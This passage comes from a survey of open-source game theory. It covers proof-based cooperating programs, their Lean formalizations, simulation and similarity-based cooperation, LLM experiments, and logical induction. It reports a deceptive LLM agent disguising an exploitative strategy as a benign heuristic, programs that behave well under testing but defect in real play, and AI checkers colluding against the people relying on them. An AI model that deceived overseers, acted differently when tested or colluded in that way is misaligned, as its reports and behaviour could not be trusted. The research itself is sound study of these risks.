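For two DupocBots, take p(k) to be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" and f(k) to be k. The theorem's assumption then holds because the program finds any proof of p(k) that is at most k characters long, and then cooperates. So the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof's length is that of one fixed argument plus about log k characters, which is well within the limit, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

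Below the threshold they may defect. With a limit of 10 characters a program can't prove anything useful, even that DefectBot defects.

Critch also proved a more general result for agents that need not be copies of each other or have the same limit. He called an agent G-fair if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation with it can be proved within k characters plus an allowance G, which grows with the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both limits are large. Critch and colleagues later showed that cooperation doesn't have to be certain for a similar result to hold. If each of two programs looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q when it finds one, then with large limits the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

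The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the theorem in 2019. The theorem turned FairBot into a real program, but not yet a practical one, because going through strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues replied that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, so a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, but they didn't build one.

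Nobody has worked out how large k has to be either. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, asks for an explicit threshold in a specific proof system and asks whether it grows only polynomially with the length of the programs. Levine also mentions a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument without explaining what needed repair. There is now a computer-checked proof for at least the case of DupocBot against itself.

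### The open problems of 2022

Critch and colleagues compare DupocBot with CupodBot(k), which reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, whereas DupocBot only protects itself from being exploited. But two CupodBots with large search limits defect against each other, as do their counterparts with unlimited searches.

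They warned that a company or government that cooperates only because it doesn't know enough to predict betrayal may start defecting once both sides reveal how they work. They therefore suggested that institutions adopt DupocBot's policy of cooperating once they know the other side will, and do so before revealing how they work. This is an analogy, because the theorems don't cover institutions that reason in ordinary language.

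Two further programs search for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof that its cooperation implies its opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection") defects if it finds a proof that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection.

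The paper ends up with ten open problems. Three are simply matches whose outcome nobody had proved: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID. Three more concern the logic:

- whether one can prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers directly to itself, instead of using a specially constructed sentence;
- whether all of provability logic has a version that keeps track of proof lengths;
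- whether the software that works out matches between modal agents could use such a logic to report how long a search each agent needs.

Another three problems are to write programs: a DupocBot that runs on an ordinary computer and cooperates with its copy, a PrudentBot with a limited proof search, and an agent for a game with a third action even more tempting and harmful than defection. The remaining problem, about evolution, is to determine when a population containing DupocBots will come to consist only of agents that reward cooperation they can verify.

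Some of these are strikingly elementary. The programs are a few lines of fully specified code, and three specialists could not say what they would do. Critch thought this was the main reason such results matter. In a blog post, *osgt is weird*, he wrote that they show how counterintuitive open-source game theory can be, and that it needs much more research before people build many agents that can read and write code.

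### The Lean libraries of 2026

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand, so they are good candidates for a proof checker. Three pieces of work in 2026 formalized them in Lean.

A. M. Berns's library *ModalAgents* covers the agents of Barasz and colleagues. These agents' proof searches are unlimited, so the library does not represent proof length.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studies bounded proof searches. It covers nine programs, which make 45 pairs when each program is also paired with itself. The paper gives hand-written proofs, checked in Lean, of the theorems that determine the outcomes. It also presents an automated system that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a Lean-verified theorem about how the strategy plays. Without human help, the system re-proved 40 of the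 45 outcomes.

The third and most thorough, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), is by largely the same group. It fixes a particular proof system and derives everything from that system's definition.

The ICML paper claims to be the first Lean 4 formalisation of proof-based open-source game theory. Berns's library is from the same year and also deals with proof-based agents, so the claim is safe only for agents with limited proof searches. The November paper claims only to be, to its authors' knowledge, the first computer-checked treatment of the theory with bounded resources, and it names Berns's library as the closest earlier work. Taken literally, this claim overlooks the ICML paper, which also has bounded searches. The two papers share most of their authors, so it makes more sense to treat them as stages of one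 project than as rivals.

Critch's 2016 paper left the proof system partly unspecified and listed properties it should have, so Duclaux and colleagues had to prove that their own system has the ones they needed. The hardest to prove was a limit on the work needed to check a proof inside the system. Critch had called it reasonable to expect this work to be proportional to the proof's length, and cited research on efficient encodings. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is a power of log k, and for large k the sixteenth power of such a length is still far below k. Proving the bound took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean.

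Language models wrote most of those lines. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models filled in the proofs over about two months. The code contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, with no gaps in the proofs, and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects here and CupodBot cooperates. The conjecture is tempting because the two programs are mirror images, which suggests that they should do opposite things. If they do, DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector.

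They saw that the first step doesn't quite work. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code, but leaves the proof checker that both programs use unchanged. For example, if the system encodes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a proof about one might be slightly longer than the matching proof about the other. One search could then succeed while the other reached its length limit without finding a proof.

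Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system, S, so that this can't happen. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout any proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms of arithmetic don't contain these symbols and the extra axiom treats them alike.

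The same has to hold for the names of programs. A sentence of S can refer to a program only by a number, and exchanging the action symbols would leave an ordinary number unchanged. Each program's name is therefore built from the action symbols, so that exchanging them turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

Suppose DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b. Swapping cooperation and defection everywhere turns each program into the other. The match is then the same one with the players' seats exchanged, but every action has become its opposite, so b is the opposite of a. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates. With the usual payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. This holds for every limit k, not just large ones.

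The result settles the conjecture for S. A proof system without this symmetry could give a different answer at some limits, though it would be odd if anything important about the two programs depended on the symmetry.

### An error in the 2022 paper

In one of their exercises for the reader, marked "easy", Critch and colleagues ask what DIMCID does against CooperateBot. Their answer is that both cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects.

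Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. That statement is equivalent to "p or q". Adding a line or two to any proof of p gives a proof of "p or q", so a short enough proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects whenever its limit on proof length is large enough. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so DIMCID behaves like DefectBot towards everyone.

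The program goes wrong because "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true as a logical implication whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate. The program was meant to test what would happen if it cooperated, and ordinary logical implication doesn't express that. This is a small case of the agenda's problem of defining "what would happen if".

The correction also settles one of the ten open problems. DIMCID always defects when its limit is large, so DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect.

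### Matches that depend on an open question

Some matches remain undecided, all for a similar reason. One is DupocBot against DBot, a program that simulates its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did there. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. It is not known whether DupocBot can find a proof of this, because it would have to prove, in at most k characters, that its own search through all proofs of up to k characters fails against DefectBot.

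A limited proof search can't always determine what a program will do. Duclaux and colleagues gave the example of a program that looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be of something false. So it finds none and defects, which means the statement that it defects is true but has no proof of k characters or fewer.

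That shows only that failed searches can't always be certified within the same limit. Whether they can in a case like DBot's depends on how long a certain consistency proof must be. For any n, S can prove that no proof in S of at most n characters ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this consistency proof must have at least n^ε characters for some ε greater than 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n characters are enough. If DupocBot did find its proof against DBot, then about n characters would be enough.

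Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 possible pairs of their twelve main programs. The other nine depend on this question. One of them, CupodBot against CIMCIC, is another of the 2022 problems. Critch and colleagues had narrowed it down to three possible outcomes, and Duclaux and colleagues proved which answers about proof length would lead to each.

Duclaux and colleagues count the problem of finding a bounded version of PrudentBot as answered, because they wrote one down. It cooperates if it can prove, within k characters, both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. But whether it works as intended also depends on the open question of whether short proofs of failure exist. If they do, it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy, as it should. Otherwise, it defects against both. The natural counterpart of the original PrudentBot's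 use of PA+1 would be a larger character limit for the DefectBot check.

### What the Lean proofs establish

Lean confirms that each theorem follows from the definitions, so nobody needs to trust the language models or read all 159,000 lines. A sceptic needs to read only ten definitions, including those of proof length, a program's name and what it means for a program to play an action. The results also depend on Lean itself and on the library of mathematical logic that the project builds on.

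People still have to judge whether those definitions match the informal problem. For example, a checker would have accepted DIMCID's definition, but that definition did not express the idea behind it.

The definitions here look faithful to the problem as Critch and colleagues posed it, except that programs in the Lean version don't carry out their searches. A program cooperates if a short enough proof exists, which is mathematically equivalent. Every outcome was proved rather than found by running the programs, since the searches would take far too long. The request for a DupocBot that runs on an ordinary computer is still unmet, and the list of checked results doesn't include Critch's wider theorem about all G-fair agents.

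Duclaux and colleagues described their programs as toys and said the main obstacle to applying the theory was how different these programs are from large neural networks.

### Which programs do well

Given these outcomes, Duclaux and colleagues asked which of eight programs a player should submit: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot, DBot and three others that simulate their opponents.

- TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent does to CooperateBot.
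- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them.

They then computed every equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of the eight, possibly at random. The equilibria fall into three groups.

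| Group | Programs the players use | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| Full defection | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. Its presence keeps defection from scoring higher than cooperation. For example, if a player uses CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third, DefectBot scores 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as cooperating. With any larger share of CooperateBot, defecting would score higher.

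An equilibrium may exist without ever being reached, so the paper also simulates populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 simulated populations, which started with random proportions of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation. DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 of them, and DupocBot alone survived in eight.

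These figures assume that the short proofs of failure don't exist, which affects two pairs in this library. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation. The choice of programs also mattered somewhat. With the addition of two "trolls", one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, the figure was 97.5%. DefectBot gains by exploiting that troll, while DupocBot gets no cooperation from it, so DupocBot can take a very long time to recover once it has become rare. These results are encouraging for DupocBot, but eight to twelve hand-picked programs are a small sample of those that someone might submit.

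### When programs see only part of each other

Real agents rarely see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. The program works out what it would do against each candidate, and cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which measures its caution. DupocBot loses its guarantee in this setting, because it may cooperate after guessing wrongly which program it faces.

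They measure transparency, t, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They produced the information in two ways. With one, a program might confuse its opponent with programs that behave similarly, and with the other, with programs whose code looks similar.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency (t) rose. With a caution of 0.8 and confusion between programs that behave alike, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 with confusion between similar code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

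Below the threshold, the populations nearly always ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. The single threshold depends on the assumption about short proofs. Under the opposite assumption, cautious programs could also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them.

The researchers are interested in this partly as a defense against collusion, since AI agents that are supposed to check one another could instead cooperate against the people relying on them. They expect transparency to have the same effect on advanced language models, but their experiments include no language models.

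One of their theorems doesn't depend on the choice of programs. It assumes that each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. Under that assumption, partial transparency doesn't change the outcomes of equilibria in which players don't randomise. They are exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Information about an opponent supports cooperation only if it is connected to what the opponent will do. Testing a program on sample inputs may not provide such information, because a program that can distinguish the tests from the real encounter can cooperate in every test and still defect against its real opponent.

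## Programs and language models that read each other's code

The proof searches described so far would take far too long to run. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaced them with simulation, adding a small element of chance so that two programs don't simulate each other forever. Other researchers have since experimented with neural networks and language models that know something about each other's decision-making. These experiments resemble the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, but their players don't search for proofs.

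### A program that simulates its opponent

Oesterheld's program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small fixed probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with itself as that program's opponent, and copies the result.

Suppose ε is 5% and two copies meet. The first copy has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. If it doesn't, it simulates the second copy, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates the first copy again. The chance that this chain contains more than n programs is 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average it contains 20 programs, and it exceeds 100 about 0.6% of the time.

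The chain ends only when a program cooperates outright, so the last program must have cooperated. The program simulating it copies that action, and so does each one above. Both players therefore cooperate and get 2.

Against DefectBot, the simulation always returns "defect", so Oesterheld's program defects 95% of the time and cooperates 5% of the time. DefectBot averages 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and Oesterheld's program averages −0.05. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot, but a player who replaced a copy of it with DefectBot would lower their own payoff from 2 to 0.15. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p. This average rises with p when ε is below 2/3, so full cooperation is the best reply. Two copies of the program are an equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 2/3.

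A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. When ε is 1%, DefectBot averages only 0.03 against the program, but the average chain between two copies grows to 100 programs. The blog post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long run times as a weakness of the approach.

The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Levels of simulation take the place of rounds. Oesterheld generalised this into a method for turning strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for the one-shot game, and proved that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that the method doesn't generally work with three or more players, and that even with two it reaches only a limited range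 of equilibria.

Although the simulating program needs no proofs, a proof-based program can reason about it. This is how the two kinds come to cooperate in Oesterheld's 2022 compatibility theorem. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with the simulator" and S be "the simulator cooperates with FairBot". PA proves:

1. □S → F, which is FairBot's rule.
2. F → S, because the simulator either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
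3. □S → S, from lines 1 and 2.
4. S, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of S and cooperates. CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Line 2, with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, is that implication, so the argument for CIMCIC doesn't use Löb's theorem.

This compatibility theorem extends the work on proof-based cooperation. The simulating program uses FairBot's policy without its proof search.

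### Cooperation based on a similarity score

Simulation still requires the opponent's complete code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which each player submits a policy, and before acting, each policy receives only a single number that measures how different the two policies are.

In the simplest example, each policy is defined by a threshold. It cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than the threshold, and defects otherwise. The reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first player cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which happens half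 the time.

If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate, and neither gains by changing. If one player lowers their threshold to 0.9 in order to defect sometimes, the gap becomes 0.1, so that player cooperates 80% of the time and the opponent 90%. With the payoffs used in this report, the player who changed gets 1.9 on average instead of 2. Policies that always defect are also in equilibrium, as they are when players can read each other's code.

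Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that showing players a single number, which measures the difference between their policies, can support every outcome that complete transparency can, provided the measure is suitable and each player gets more than the other could hold them down to. Their construction resembles Tennenholtz's copy-matching program. The measure is 0 if the players submit exactly the intended pair of policies and 1 otherwise, and each policy punishes the other player when it is 1. This measure is unnatural, but under more natural restrictions they proved that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, so the players don't have to bargain over which equilibrium to choose.

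They then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. To make the Prisoner's Dilemma more complex, they replaced its two actions with two functions for a network to approximate, one for cooperation and one for defection. The closer a player's network comes to the first function, the more fully the player cooperates. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The difference score is the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. They trained the networks in turns, adjusting each one to score as well as possible against the current version of the other.

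All 26 runs that started from random networks ended in defection or something very close to it, with an average payoff of −5.26. This happened because cooperating only with similar opponents raises a network's payoff when the opponent already does the same, and a random network doesn't.

In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated networks. By the end of this preparation, the networks cooperated almost fully. They unlearned some of this cooperation in the self-interested training that followed, but 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77. So self-interested training can preserve a fair amount of similarity-based cooperation deliberately trained in beforehand, but it didn't produce any on its own in these runs.

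Hutter had run into the same difficulty with fully transparent players in an experiment published in 2020. Hutter fixed the structure of the programs, borrowing it from Oesterheld's work on simulation-based program equilibrium, and left only a few parameters to learn. Ordinary training again failed to find cooperation, but methods in which each learner takes into account how its own behaviour shapes the other's learning did find it.

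The link between similarity scores and proof-based cooperation is weaker, amounting to a resemblance. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues count the copy-matching program and CIMCIC as similarity-based, but not the programs of Barasz and colleagues or of Critch. Their theorem on attainable outcomes is a counterpart of Tennenholtz's and does not depend on Löb's theorem.

### Language models and similarity

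In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and had them choose an action in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

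Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the grounds that it couldn't influence the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

The models that did respond mostly reasoned selfishly. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turned this into a formal model in which a player who considers switching actions assumes that the opponent will also switch with probability b. In their game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. A player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection therefore expects 3(1 − b) + b = 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if b is above 1/2. This reasoning treats a correlation between the players'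 choices as a reason to act, which causal decision theory rejects, so the agenda's question of "what would happen if" an agent acted differently still applies.

The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was informative. Kundu and colleagues told them that the scores came from various tests, including moral dilemmas, science questions, and random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference to how much they cooperated. Only two of the five models in this test, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, recognised that similarity between random sequences was irrelevant, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score reached 100%. Unlike FairBot, which cooperates only when it has a guarantee about its opponent, these models often cooperated because of an uninformative score.

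### Language models that write programs for each other to read

Language models can also write the programs that play the original version of the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. Models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public Python library, and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

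OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct. Removing comments and replacing class names barely changed its score (88.0%), and replacing almost every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered it only to 84.2%, so the model wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Several models without built-in reasoning also scored above 80% when asked to reason step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These are good results for models from 2025, but they are predictions about one very simple opponent, and 88% accuracy falls short of the certainty FairBot needs.

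In the main experiment, pairs of agents based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and can collect their own coins or their opponent's, and taking an opponent's coin makes the opponent lose points. Each match had ten "meta-rounds". Between meta-rounds, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and could rewrite its own program. The programs also received each other's current source code as text when they ran.

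Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each agent one of three objectives: to maximise its score, to do so cooperatively, or to do so with deception where it helped. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. The deceptive ones made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. One deceptive agent planned a Coin Game program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and instructed the programmer to disguise this as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained a model of how the opponent chose moves, based on the opponent's previous code, and never read the current code.

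The programs used their opponent's code most in the first meta-round, and much less after that. The agents still adapted to each other, but they did so between meta-rounds, by reading the old program and writing a new one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and moved towards variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of moves.

Because the games lasted ten rounds, it is hard to say how much of the cooperation came from reading code. A program in a one-shot game can respond only to its opponent's code, but over ten rounds it can also reward and punish earlier moves. The same problem affects a smaller experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively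 and falling back on tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive, and two programs that did this without reading each other's code would also cooperate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. The researchers describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. But they compared only three kinds of prompt, while a program equilibrium requires that no player could do better by switching to any other program.

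The paper credits Tennenholtz for the game, so the experiment borrows from program equilibrium. The experiment resembles proof-based cooperation but doesn't use it. The paper cites proof-based cooperation as part of the theoretical background and lists formal verification of the programs as something it did not attempt.

### Code as a substitute for neural networks

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, came to the same idea from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where each agent must keep adjusting to others that are also learning. Reading the others' policies directly would help, but a neural network's policy is stored in millions or billions of numbers, so they proposed having a language model write the policies as code instead.

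The method improves the prompts given to o4-mini without changing the model's weights. It uses written feedback in place of the numerical gradients of ordinary training. One agent's program stays fixed while the language model reads it and writes a reply. The feedback consists of any error messages and a record of how the reply performed. After several revisions, the agents swap roles.

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues restate the Löbian argument that two FairBots cooperate and are in equilibrium. They describe their own method as a relaxation of this argument, in which a language model's understanding of the code replaces a formal proof. That description is explicit enough to count as a borrowing, but the borrowing is loose, because the finished programs don't search for proofs or receive the opponent's code as an input. Only the language model reads that code, before the game starts.

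The experiments don't test the part of the theory that the appendix explains, because none of them is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In three of the four tasks, each player chooses one of three actions, and both always receive the same payoff, so neither can gain by betraying the other. The difficulty is agreeing on the best pair of actions. The agents quickly found the best outcome in all three. In one of these games, both final programs choose the first action every time, and a comment in one of them reads "I am matching your cooperation. Please keep playing 0."

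In the fourth task, two agents on a grid had to collect food that neither could pick up alone. Results varied widely from one revision to the next and got worse towards the end, so the method returned the programs from the 16th step, which had the best average. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the results weren't yet stable. They said they released their work as a technical report because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had published the central idea first.

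### Mediators, contracts and binding promises

Reading code is only one way to make cooperation safe for a selfish player. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four other ways, using six language models and four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

- With *repetition*, the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- With *reputation*, partners change but can see each other's records.
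- With *mediation*, players can let a third party act for them, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- With *contracts*, players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four can support cooperation in equilibrium, though repetition and the fuller version of reputation require enough expected future rounds. In practice the models used some of the four much better than others. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection in favour of the more successful models, which wasn't possible for reputation.

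| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including former partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation is the closest of these to program equilibrium. A mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma could cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. This gives players the same incentives as Tennenholtz's copy-matching program, but they only have to understand one public plan rather than read each other's code.

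CoopEval doesn't test code reading, though Tewolde and colleagues name it as a possible addition. In a later essay, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggested that the models may do better with mechanisms whose consequences are easy to see. A contract states the new incentives outright, whereas a reputation takes some interpretation. If that is right, source code could be one of the harder mechanisms to use, although language models' coding ability might make up for it.

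Kundu and colleagues roughly compared these results with their own. Similarity scores based on moral or personality tests recovered about 72% of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, slightly more than mediation had. Scores based on a very difficult knowledge test recovered almost nothing, because the models gave such different answers that they nearly always defected.

*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, also 2026) replaces code reading with a binding promise. Each agent acts through a wrapper, where it attests that it will cooperate or defect, and the wrapper enforces that choice. Ondras used Lean to prove that attesting cooperation is never worse than attesting defection and is sometimes better. Because the proofs are about the wrapper, the agents can remain completely opaque and don't have to find any proofs themselves.

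The theorem covers games with the structure of a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate, but risky if they might not. It doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does better by defecting even if the other is certain to cooperate, so it doesn't replace the result about FairBot. The theorem also assumes a trustworthy source of information about the attestations. Ondras states that assumption formally in Lean and gives one example of a source that satisfies it and one that doesn't. The secure hardware and digital identities that might provide such a source in practice appear only as design sketches.

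Both works resemble research on cooperation by proof, but their results don't build on it. They deal with the same failure to cooperate, and both mention program equilibrium.

### The problem of unreadable weights

The most obvious objection to applying this theory is that deployed models are large neural networks, not ten-line programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible, so it uses simulation instead.

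A network would have difficulty even reading another network's weights. It must process at least as many numbers as the other contains, and if the other has to do the same in return, both must keep growing. Lin and colleagues add that networks with very different lists of weights can behave identically, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the list without changing the behaviour. A player that simulates its opponent doesn't have to interpret the weights, but it still needs a copy it can run, and companies rarely give their models to competitors.

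One reply is to let the network choose a commitment that is easier to inspect than the network itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) argued in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* that computer systems could become much better than people at making their workings understandable and at making complicated conditional commitments, and that technologies such as smart contracts could help. A model could write a short program to act for it, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, and other players could then analyse that program, which in principle makes proofs practical again. But the other players need assurance that the program they read is the one that will act, and that the model can't overrule it later.

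The other reply is that complete information isn't necessary. The threshold policies cooperate on the basis of one noisy number, and Duclaux and colleagues found cooperation among simple programs that could only partly identify each other. But the players need a source for that number, and it has to reflect how the other player will behave in the game at hand. Anyone able to choose the score could easily have exploited the language models that cooperated because of matching coin tosses.

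## Logical induction: the definition, the algorithm and what was proved

FairBot and similar programs act only on what they can prove, and they treat all unproved statements alike. But even when someone can't settle a mathematical question, some opinions about it are more reasonable than others. For example, someone who can't calculate a distant digit of π should think it about 10% likely to be a 7, and shouldn't be nearly certain that it's a 9 without a reason. Logical induction is a theory of how a program could assign probabilities like these and improve them as it calculates.

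Ordinary probability theory does not allow the 10%, because its rules require anyone who is sure of arithmetic to be sure of the digit too. The best-known argument for those rules, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting. Suppose someone gives "the digit is a 7" a probability of 10% and "the digit is not a 7" a probability of 80%, and so sells a bet that pays $1 on the first for 10 cents and one on the second for 80 cents. A bookmaker can buy both bets for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever the digit is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. A reasoner can rule out Dutch books only by obeying the rules of probability.

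For mathematical questions this standard is far too high. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has calculated it can buy the first bet for 10 cents and be certain of $1. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a reasoner is safe from such bookmakers only if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. He wanted a weaker standard, as Ian Hacking had in 1967, and Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one in 2016. Their standard allows a bookmaker to win some money, but no efficiently computable betting strategy can win without limit while risking only a fixed amount.

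### The market

The definition describes a market in mathematical statements that opens once a day, forever.

A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n and never withdraws any. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano Arithmetic (PA) that has a proof of at most n characters. This process is reliable but slow, and the aim is to predict which sentences it will output.

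The reasoner expresses its opinions as prices. On day n it computes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10%. The reasoner must buy or sell any quantity of shares at these prices when asked.

A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. For each of finitely many sentences, the strategy gives a formula that calculates the number of shares to buy or sell from all the prices up to and including that day's. The formulas must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write down its strategy for day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.

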